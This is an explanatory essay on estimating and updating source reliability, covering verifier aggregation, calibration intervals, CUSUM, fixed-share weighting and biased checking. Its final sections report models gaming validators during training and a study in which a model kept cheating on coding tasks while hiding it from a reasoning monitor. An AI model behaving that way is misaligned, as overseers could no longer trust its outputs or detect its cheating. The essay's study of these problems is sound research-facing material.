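| Verifier | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when Y and Z share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Y | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Z | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

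Weaver estimates each verifier's accuracy separately for right and wrong answers, so it requires an estimate of how often answers are right overall. It makes this estimate using questions with known answers, which are 1% of the total, or about 5 to 10. It also drops verifiers that seem uninformative.

Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. Weaver then combined 33 verifiers to choose one answer for each question.

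| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer written | 68.4% |
| Most common of the 100 answers | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice among the 100 | 91.9% |

Not all of the 15.5-point gain over majority vote comes from estimating reliability, because the majority vote counted only the model's own answers and used no verifiers. When both methods used the same verifiers, Weaver's weights beat a plain average by 2.4 to 10.1 points, depending on the questions.

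The agreement patterns seem to help when few answers are known. Ordinary statistical methods found weights that worked better than a plain average when they had every answer, but their accuracy dropped by about 20% on average when they had only 1% of the answers.

The team also tried fitting separate weights for easy and hard questions, which raises the problem of question classes again. They sorted the questions by how many of the model's answers were correct, and a user without the correct answers could only guess that number.

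### AGORA

Dawid and Skene's algorithm needs many cases when judges give ratings instead of yes-or-no answers. On a five-point scale, each judge has 25 rates, one for every combination of true and reported rating, so 50 items provide little data for most of them. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, describes a method that needs only five numbers per judge. One measures how sharply the judge's ratings rise with an item's quality, and the other four are how good an item must be to earn each rating above the lowest. Harsh and generous judges can therefore both be informative, while a judge whose ratings barely change with quality gets almost no influence.

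Ahn compared the results with human ratings of news summaries, conversations and translations. The comparison used rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the items in the same order. For ratings, the mean usually replaces the majority vote.

| 50 items from each set | Mean of the judges | Dawid and Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.526 | 0.529 | 0.550 |
| Conversations | 0.668 | 0.678 | 0.696 |
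| Translations | 0.402 | 0.399 | 0.409 |

With all 1,600 summaries, Dawid and Skene's algorithm reached 0.555 and AGORA 0.556, so AGORA's advantage on summaries depends on having few items. The gains over the mean are also modest, and these five judges were deliberately chosen to be uneven. Across 30 random groups of five judges, AGORA with 50 items beat the mean by an average of only 0.008 for summaries and 0.003 for conversations, and matched it for translations.

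Ahn found that weighting tends to help more when some judges agree with the rest much more than others do, which can be measured without human ratings. AGORA also worked well when Ahn added judges who rated at random, but random judges don't share errors. If a group of judges all preferred long summaries, they would agree closely with each other, and AGORA could not distinguish that preference from good judgement.

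### Why a source cannot certify itself

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel described in 2000 a driver called Roxanne who never checks whether her fuel gauge works. Whenever it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge is therefore right this time. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Stewart Cohen raised a similar problem in 2002 for any theory that says a source can give us knowledge before we know that it is reliable. Such a theory seems to make evidence of reliability far too easy to get.

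Twenty of these checks would give Roxanne's gauge a perfect record and an estimated reliability of 0.95. But the gauge would have passed every check even if it were stuck on "full", so each check has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change her opinion of the gauge. Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with her reasoning. Some hold that she needed independent reason to trust the gauge before she could learn anything from it. But we would need a reason to trust that reason too, which threatens to leave us without a starting point. Others say she can believe the gauge about the fuel, but that a check it couldn't fail is no evidence that it's reliable. On either view, anyone keeping a record of a source's reliability must learn the outcomes from something other than that source.

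A group of sources can have the same problem. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) avoid part of it in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* by comparing each model judge with a prediction based only on the other judges, so that no judge helps to confirm itself. They also swap the order of the answers to see whether the verdicts change. Using these signals without any known answers, they picked the half of a panel's verdicts that seemed most reliable. On one set of general knowledge questions, 6% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with 23% of all verdicts. But this method can't detect a mistake that every judge makes regardless of the order of the answers.

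Even when sources are independent, their agreement rates alone can't distinguish reliable sources from ones that are usually wrong. In the example with X, Y and Z, the equation (2*a* − 1)² = 0.64 has two solutions, 0.9 and 0.1. Three verifiers that are wrong 90%, 80% and 70% of the time would agree with each other exactly as often as three that are right at those rates. Methods that use only agreement therefore have to assume that most sources do better than chance.

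### How few outside outcomes can suffice

One known answer gives strong evidence about which of those two solutions is correct. If X gets it right, the odds that X is the accurate version rise by a factor of 9, and a second right answer brings the total increase to a factor of 81.

Finding shared errors takes more checking. About 9% of the unanimous verdicts from Kohli's nine models were wrong, so someone who checked 32 of those verdicts at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. If the models' errors had been independent, the chance would have been under 1%, so finding even one would be strong evidence that the models share errors. It wouldn't show which models are responsible or what they have in common.

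The number needed depends on what the outcomes are for.

| Purpose | Known outcomes |
|---|---|
| Tell whether an accurate source or its mirror image is giving the reports | 1 or 2 |
| Tell Weaver how often answers are right | 5 to 10 questions |
| Detect that unanimous verdicts are wrong 9% of the time | About 30 |
| Choose between ways of combining votes | 100 |
| Measure one source's accuracy to within 5 points either way, if it is about 0.82 | About 230 |

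*Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (Zhang, Jones and colleagues, 2026) shows why a few outcomes can matter so much. A language model wrote small programs to check whether a room plan or a poster matched its description, and a person marked about ten designs as right or wrong. Weaver failed when it used only its usual filter, which removes verifiers that nearly always give the same verdict. When the team also used the marked designs to remove poor programs, Weaver generally did better than a majority vote. Ten designs could expose programs that kept rejecting good designs, even though they were too few to measure any program's accuracy precisely.

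The 100 in the table comes from Hossain and colleagues, who used trusted examples to choose between a majority vote and rules that discount judges with shared errors. They ended up choosing the majority vote on each of eight sets of fact-checking questions. They see the check as protection against using the wrong rule, since the best rule depended on whether most judges or only a few shared a mistake.

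*Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment*, a study of whether invasive fish would settle in Lake Erie, suggests that even one or two seed questions could predict how a forecast combined using Cooke's weights would compare with one using equal weights. But the study covered only one panel, and predicting which of two combined forecasts will do better is much easier than ranking the experts.

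Outside outcomes need to be independent of the sources but don't have to be infallible. If the workshop scores its agents against the data sheet, an agent that copied the sheet will look perfect. A load test with a slightly inaccurate scale would be a better standard, because the scale's errors are unrelated to the sheet's. If the workshop can run only thirty tests, it should use some of them on brackets that every source approved, since a mistake all the sources share will never show up as a disagreement.

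## How to keep reliability estimates current

A record of 170 correct judgements out of 200 is good evidence about an engineer's next judgement only if she and the questions have stayed much the same. Sources can change, as when a scale wears with use or a company replaces the model behind an agent but keeps the product's name. The questions can change too. An engineer who knows steel may start getting questions about carbon fibre, or a factory may start making its brackets from an alloy that nobody in the workshop has tested. If only the engineer becomes less accurate, she has probably changed, but if the data sheet and the planning system's own calculation also become less accurate in the same month, the brackets have probably become harder to judge.

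When someone announces a change to a source, the system can immediately give the old record less weight. Suppose a search tool was right 180 times out of 200 before its maker released a new version. The new version probably resembles the old one, so the system might keep the old record but count it as only ten results, nine right and one wrong. If the new version gets six of its first ten answers right, its estimated reliability is 15/20, or 0.75. With the old record at full weight, the estimate would be 186/210, or 0.89.

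Many changes come without an announcement, and people who look after measuring instruments have detailed rules for those.

### How laboratories decide when to recalibrate

A workshop checks its scale with a reference weight, a better-equipped laboratory checks that weight against its own, and so on up to a national institute. Metrologists, who study measurement, call a result traceable if an unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a recognised reference. Wear or dirt can change the mass of any weight in the chain, so each needs its own recalibration schedule. In the United States, NIST's *Good Measurement Practice for Assignment and Adjustment of Calibration Intervals* (2019) gives laboratories starting intervals.

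| Standard | First interval, in months |
|---|---|
| Balance for calibrating weights | 12 |
| Reference kilogram, calibrated by NIST | 48 |
| Cast-iron weights | 6, until data show that they are stable |
| Liquid-in-glass thermometer | 6 |
| 18-inch steel rule | 120 |

The interval also depends on how much the instrument contributes to a measurement's uncertainty. NIST wants an interval that meets a 99% reliability target if a component contributes more than 25% of the uncertainty, and a 95% target if it contributes between 1% and 25%. Suppose 5% of scales of a certain type drift out of their limits in a year, at a steady rate. A laboratory that wants 95% of them to be within limits at their next calibration can wait twelve months, but one that wants 99% can wait only about ten weeks.

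The first interval between an instrument's calibrations is a guess that later calibrations should correct. OIML's *Directrices para la determinación de intervalos de recalibración de instrumentos de medición* (2022), written with ILAC, the international association of accreditation bodies, advises against fixed intervals unless a standard or prescribed method requires one. New instruments need more frequent calibration because nobody knows yet how they drift. The guidelines describe five ways to revise an interval.

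| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staircase | Lengthen the interval if the error is well inside the permitted limit, otherwise shorten it | A very long interval puts many results in doubt if the instrument fails |
| Control chart | Plot the errors over time and calculate the drift | Requires considerable knowledge of how the instrument varies |
| Hours in use | Recalibrate after a set amount of use | Misses drift on the shelf |
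| Quick checks | Test key readings often with a portable device, and recalibrate fully when one fails | The device may not test the faulty reading, and may itself drift |
| Other statistics | Analyse individual or group histories, such as those of many identical instruments | Takes a lot of effort |

Suppose a technician adjusts a scale and then checks it every three months with a 100 kg weight. It reads 100.0, then 100.2, then 100.4 kg. If the permitted error is 0.5 kg, the scale will exceed it about seven and a half months after each adjustment, so he should recalibrate it every six months.

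NIST rules out lack of money, loss of competent staff and poor tracking of due dates as reasons for a laboratory to extend a calibration interval. These would be equally bad reasons to keep trusting an agent that nobody has tested since its last update.

### What happens to earlier results

When a scale turns out to be wrong, its past results become doubtful too. Kramer (2021), in *ISO/IEC 17025:2017 Section 7.10 "Nonconforming Work" & Section 8.6 "Improvement"*, points out that without checks between calibrations, the instrument could have gone wrong at any time since its last calibration. If it passed a quick check in September and failed in December, only the results since September are in doubt.

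The international standard for testing laboratories requires them to take a suspect instrument out of service until they have verified that it works (quoted by the accreditation body PJLA, 2022). They must also analyse the effect on previous results and, where necessary, notify customers and recall the work. Australia's accreditation body, NATA, gives more specific advice in *Meeting test method requirements for equipment out of calibration* (2021). The laboratory should work out how much the error could have changed each result, then reissue the reports with an explanation if the effect is minimal, or withdraw them if it is significant.

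Suppose the workshop's brackets must hold 500 kg, and its scale was reading 3% high. A bracket that seemed to hold 520 kg really held about 505 kg, so it still meets the requirement and only its report needs a correction. One that seemed to hold 510 kg really held about 495 kg, so the workshop must withdraw its approval.

NATA also covers a sound instrument that has been used outside the range in which it was checked. Its example is a load cell, a device for measuring force, that a laboratory calibrated from 5 to 50 kilonewtons but used down to 0.5. The bracket that broke at 430 kg would fall in the unchecked range, since that load exerts about 4.2 kilonewtons. If the cell passes a new calibration in the lower range and had passed one there before, the earlier results are probably fine. If it passes but had never been checked there, the laboratory amends its reports. If it fails, the laboratory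 withdraws every report that relied on the lower range.

If a steel engineer has been answering questions about carbon fibre, someone should likewise test her knowledge of carbon fibre before deciding what to do with her answers. A planning system can follow this procedure only if it has recorded which reports each of its conclusions rests on. If it has stored only the conclusions, it can lower its reliability estimate for the load cell but can't find the approvals that depended on the cell's readings.

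### Forgetting old results gradually

A laboratory can test a scale with a known weight at any time, but engineers and agents usually learn outcomes one at a time, so the system has to update its reliability estimate as each one arrives.

The simplest rule adds a point for every correct report and subtracts one for every false report. Hunter and Tadey, in *A System for Updating Trust and Performing Belief Revision*, use a version of it to illustrate their software. The software keeps separate records of how well a source can tell different situations apart, so a radio announcer can gain trust about sunshine without gaining any about humidity. But under the simple rule, a source that is right 90 times out of 100 and then drops to 50% accuracy keeps its 80-point lead indefinitely, because its later gains and losses cancel out on average. Hunter and Tadey don't claim that these are the best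 rules, and their software lets users give some reports more weight than others.

An average falls after such a drop, but slowly. Ten reports later, the source has been right about 95 times out of 110, and its average is still 0.86. Exponential forgetting gives old results less weight each time a new one arrives:

new estimate = *f* × old estimate + (1 − *f*) × latest result

The new estimate is *f* × the old estimate + (1 − *f*) × the latest result, where *f* is the forgetting factor and the latest result is 1 if the report was right and 0 if it was wrong. With *f* = 0.9, a result has 90% of its original weight after one more report, 81% after two and 35% after ten. If a source with an estimate of 0.90 starts being right only half the time, the latest result averages 0.5, so the estimate falls on average to 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86 after one report, 0.82 after two, 0.79 after three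 and 0.64 after ten.

| Reports since the drop | Plain average | Forgetting factor 0.98 | Forgetting factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Multiplying the weight of older results by a factor *f* each time a new result arrives makes the estimate noisier. In the long run, the estimate is only as precise as a plain average of (1 + *f*)/(1 − *f*) results, which is 19 for a factor of 0.9 and 99 for a factor of 0.98. If a source stays at 90%, its estimate will typically be off by about 0.07 with a factor of 0.9 and 0.03 with a factor of 0.98. The order of the results matters too. With a factor of 0.9, five right answers followed by five wrong ones take the estimate from 0.90 to about 0.55, but five wrong followed by five right take it to 0.72. The system can choose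 a factor by checking which one would have best predicted the source's past results.

Forgetting can also depend on time. Suppose nobody has consulted an engineer for two years, and the system now counts her 90 right answers out of 100 as 9 out of 10. If it combines this reduced record with that of similar engineers, which still counts as 15 right and 5 wrong, her estimate falls from 0.88 to 0.80.

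### Detecting a change and starting again

Forgetting old results discards good data even when the source's reliability hasn't changed. The alternative is to keep the full record until there is evidence of a change. A common way to detect one is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. It continually compares two hypotheses, in this case that the source is still right 90% of the time and that it has dropped to 50%.

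A wrong answer has a probability of 0.5 if the source's reliability has dropped and 0.1 if it hasn't, so it multiplies the odds of a drop by 5, which adds 2.32 doublings to the score. A right answer multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.9, which subtracts 0.85 doublings. The score is kept from going below zero so that a long run of right answers can't hide a later drop. Suppose the alarm goes off when the score reaches 5.

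| Report | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Right | −0.85 | 0 |
| Wrong | +2.32 | 2.32 |
| Right | −0.85 | 1.47 |
| Wrong | +2.32 | 3.80 |
| Wrong | +2.32 | 6.12, alarm |

Three wrong reports in any five will set off this alarm. If the source's accuracy drops to 50%, the alarm goes off after about seven reports on average. If accuracy stays at 90%, a false alarm occurs about once every 215 reports. A system that watches twenty sources, each reporting once a day, would therefore have a false alarm about every eleven days. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but slows detection.

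After an alarm, the system should start its new estimate of the source's reliability from the average for similar sources, give that average little weight, and collect new results quickly. It should not base the estimate on the reports that triggered the alarm. In the table, three of the last four answers were wrong, which would give an estimate of 0.25, but that is probably too low because the same run of errors set off the alarm.

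CUSUM works best for a sudden drop of about the expected size. A source that loses one point of accuracy a month may cause trouble long before the alarm goes off, and forgetting tracks that kind of decline better. CUSUM also needs known outcomes. For a model that may be replaced under the same name, a developer can get them by asking the same fifty questions with known answers every week. A drop from 45 right to 35 would be hard to explain by chance, but a drop to 42 could easily be chance. Like a laboratory's quick checks, these questions can miss a decline in something they don't cover. If they leak into the model's training data, it may also answer correctly only because it has seen them before.

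### Following the best source as it changes

Sometimes the system doesn't need each source's exact reliability and only has to decide which one to follow. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, studied this problem for cases where one source is best for a while and then another takes over. Their fixed-share algorithm gives every source a weight and updates the weights in two steps after each outcome. In the notation of Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, the steps for source *j* are:

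loss step: *v*ⱼ = *p*ⱼ × *e*^(−*η* × loss of *j*), divided by the total of these for all sources

share step: new *p*ⱼ = (1 − *α*) × *v*ⱼ + *α*/*d*

Here *p*ⱼ is the source's weight, *d* is the number of sources, and the loss ranges from 0 (right) to 1 (wrong). The rate *η* determines how heavily a mistake counts. The share step takes a fraction *α* of the total weight and divides it equally among all the sources, including those that have been doing badly. Koolen and van Erven (2010), in *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share*, interpret *α* as the probability in each round that the best source has changed.

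Suppose an engineer is right and an agent is wrong 20 times in a row, and then they swap. Each mistake halves a source's weight before the weights are rescaled, and *α* is either 0 or 0.1.

| Rounds after the swap | Agent's weight without sharing | Agent's weight with sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.000002 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.000008 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

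Without sharing, the agent needs as many good rounds to recover as it had bad ones, whereas with sharing it overtakes the engineer after three good rounds. The drawback of sharing is that a source that is always wrong keeps about 9% of the influence.

The guarantee compares the algorithm with someone who knows in hindsight exactly when the best source changed and which source was best in each stretch. For *n* sources, *k* changes and ℓ reports, Herbster and Warmuth prove that the algorithm's extra loss grows no faster than *k* log *n* + *k* log(ℓ/*k*) for suitable ways of scoring predictions. When the loss is just the chance of following a source that is wrong, the bound from Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues is weaker:

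extra loss ≤ √( (*T*/2) × (*m* ln *d* + *T* *h*(*m*/*T*)) )

Here *T* is the number of reports, *m* is the number of stretches, and *h*(*x*) is −*x* ln *x* − (1 − *x*) ln(1 − *x*). With ten sources and four stretches, the algorithm makes on average at most 133 extra mistakes in 1,000 reports (13%), 472 in 10,000 (5%) and about 1,640 in 100,000 (2%), so the guarantee is weak over a short run.

The guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one an opponent chose in advance to cause trouble, as long as someone sets *α* and *η* well for the number of reports and changes, and the system learns after every round how each source did. The guarantee is only relative to how well the sources do, so if every source is wrong half the time, the algorithm is too. A source's weight reflects how it compares with the others, so the weight can't replace the error rates in Bayes' rule.

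A source that learns can also predict worse because of what it remembers. In an artificial example by Koolen and van Erven with ten stretches of 100 outcomes, a learner that had seen all the data predicted far worse than a fresh copy that learned only from the current stretch. An agent that remembers how the factory's old steel behaved may do worse on the new steel than an agent with no memory of either.

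### Which reports to check

All three methods depend on knowing whether reports turned out to be correct, but checking every report is usually impractical. People tend to check a report when something contradicts it, which biases the record.

Suppose an engineer judges 1,000 brackets and gets 900 right. An agent judges the same brackets and gets 80% of them right, with errors unrelated to hers. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong.

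| | Brackets | Engineer right | Her apparent reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent disagrees | 260 | 180 | 0.69 |
| Agent agrees | 740 | 720 | 0.97 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 0.90 |

A workshop that checks only the disagreements will conclude that the engineer is right 69% of the time. It will underrate the agent even more, at 31% instead of 80%, and it will never find the 20 brackets that both misjudged.

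The solution is to check a random sample of reports from each group and correct for the different rates of checking. Suppose the workshop checks half of the disagreements and one in twenty of the agreements. Each checked disagreement counts as two brackets, and each checked agreement as twenty. On average, the workshop will find 90 right and 40 wrong among the disagreements it checks, and 36 right and 1 wrong among the agreements. The corrected count is 2 × 90 + 20 × 36 = 900 right out of 1,000, or 0.90. Without the correction, her estimated reliability would be 126/167, or 0.75.

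Disagreements deserve extra checks because their outcomes are harder to predict. In this example, the most precise way to measure the engineer's reliability happens to be splitting the checks equally between agreements and disagreements, although there are nearly three times as many agreements. With 160 checks, the typical error would be 1.9 percentage points, compared with 2.4 if the workshop ignored the groups and chose brackets at random.

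If the aim is to prevent accidents, the workshop should also consider how much harm each bracket's failure would do. The engineer is wrong about 31% of the brackets on which the agent disagrees and 2.7% of the others. Checking an undisputed bracket is therefore more useful than checking a disputed one if its failure would do at least twelve times as much harm, for example because it hangs over a walkway. But the workshop should still check a few undisputed brackets whose failure would do little harm.

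### Sources that respond to being rated

Random checks have another advantage if the source knows that someone is keeping score. Suppose an agent answers 95 easy questions correctly and then gets four out of five important ones wrong. Its score is 0.96 if all questions count equally, but 0.42 if each important question counts 50 times as much as an easy one. Scoring easy and important questions separately would also reveal the problem, but there may be few important questions to judge by.

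Forgetting old reports helps a source that mixes lies with honest reports. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, one lie lowers its estimate from 0.90 to 0.81, and seven honest reports more than restore it. The CUSUM alarm never goes off if the source lies in every fourth report, because the three correct reports in between return the score to zero. The system can forget failures more slowly than successes, but this also penalizes honest sources for bad luck.

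*Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) examines manipulation in a network where anyone can run a program that scores language models' answers from 0 to 10. The study simulated scorers that added random noise, raised scores, lowered them, or behaved honestly most of the time but occasionally gave a very different score. The median, and an average that leaves out the extremes, matched the study's stand-in for the correct scores better than a simple average did and were less sensitive to manipulation. If five scorers give an answer 7, 7, 8, 8 and 0, the mean is 6 but the median is 7. The median stops helping once most of the scorers on an answer are manipulators.

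The team also tried giving each scorer a trust weight, which changes according to how far its score is from the consensus:

new weight = old weight × (1 + *λ*(0.5 − *deviation*/10))

*λ* sets the learning rate, and each scorer's weight has an upper and a lower limit. A scorer loses weight only when it is more than 5 points from the consensus. One that is always 3 points too generous still gains weight, though more slowly than an honest scorer that is typically 1 point off. Given enough rounds, both reach the upper limit and count equally. A scorer that is 8 points off once in ten rounds and honest otherwise also reaches the limit. The rule works better against large, frequent deviations than against careful manipulation. A stricter cut-off would help, but it would also penalise honest scorers that disagree with a mistaken majority. Comparing scorers with randomly checked outcomes instead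 of the consensus avoids that problem.

### Validators that lose value through training

A source can exploit the way someone rates it even without a motive. Developers often train an AI system by rewarding outputs that pass a validator, such as a set of software tests or another model that scores answers. Anything that makes an output pass then becomes more common, whether or not it makes the output correct.

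Suppose a set of tests passes 90% of correct programs and 10% of faulty ones, and half of a model's programs are correct. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 9, so a program that passes is 90% likely to be correct. The developers then train the model to pass the tests.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that are correct | 50% | 70% |
| Correct programs that pass | 90% | 99% |
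| Faulty programs that pass | 10% | 80% |
| All programs that pass | 50% | 93% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 9 | 1.2 |
| Chance that a passing program is correct | 90% | 74% |

The model has improved, but a pass is now much weaker evidence that its program is correct. Someone who combined the old ratio of 9 with the new share of correct programs would conclude that a passing program is 95% likely to be correct.

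These figures are invented, but experiments show the same process. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimised language models against a learned scorer and used a second scorer to represent the true goal. As optimisation continued, the second scorer's ratings rose and then fell, while the first scorer's ratings kept improving. In a 2025 experiment by Shafayat and colleagues, which used the majority of the model's own answers as the validator, accuracy also rose and then collapsed.

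In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found that a validator can lose its value in a way that is harder to see. They used one model to read another's written reasoning and flag attempts to cheat on coding tasks. The monitor worked well until they also used it in training to penalise the reasoning it flagged. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing it in its reasoning. A drop in alarms alone therefore couldn't show whether the model was cheating less or the monitor had become less reliable.

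The most direct way to keep a validator's reliability estimate current is to measure the validator again after training a model against it. If people examine 50 randomly chosen programs that passed and find 13 faulty, the share of passing programs that are faulty is probably between 16% and 40%. This estimate depends on people spotting the faults, and a model trained to satisfy a validator may have learned to produce mistakes that people overlook too.

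Developers can also stop training early, before the validator's score diverges from the true results, but they need another measure of the true results to know when to stop. Combining several validators makes it harder to satisfy them all by accident, unless the validators make the same mistakes.

Another defence is to keep one validator out of training. It stays informative for longer, but becomes less so as developers use its results to choose between models. Suppose developers train twenty versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and test each on its own random set of 100 questions. The best version will typically score about 87% by luck. To measure its true accuracy, they have to test it on questions that were not used to choose it.
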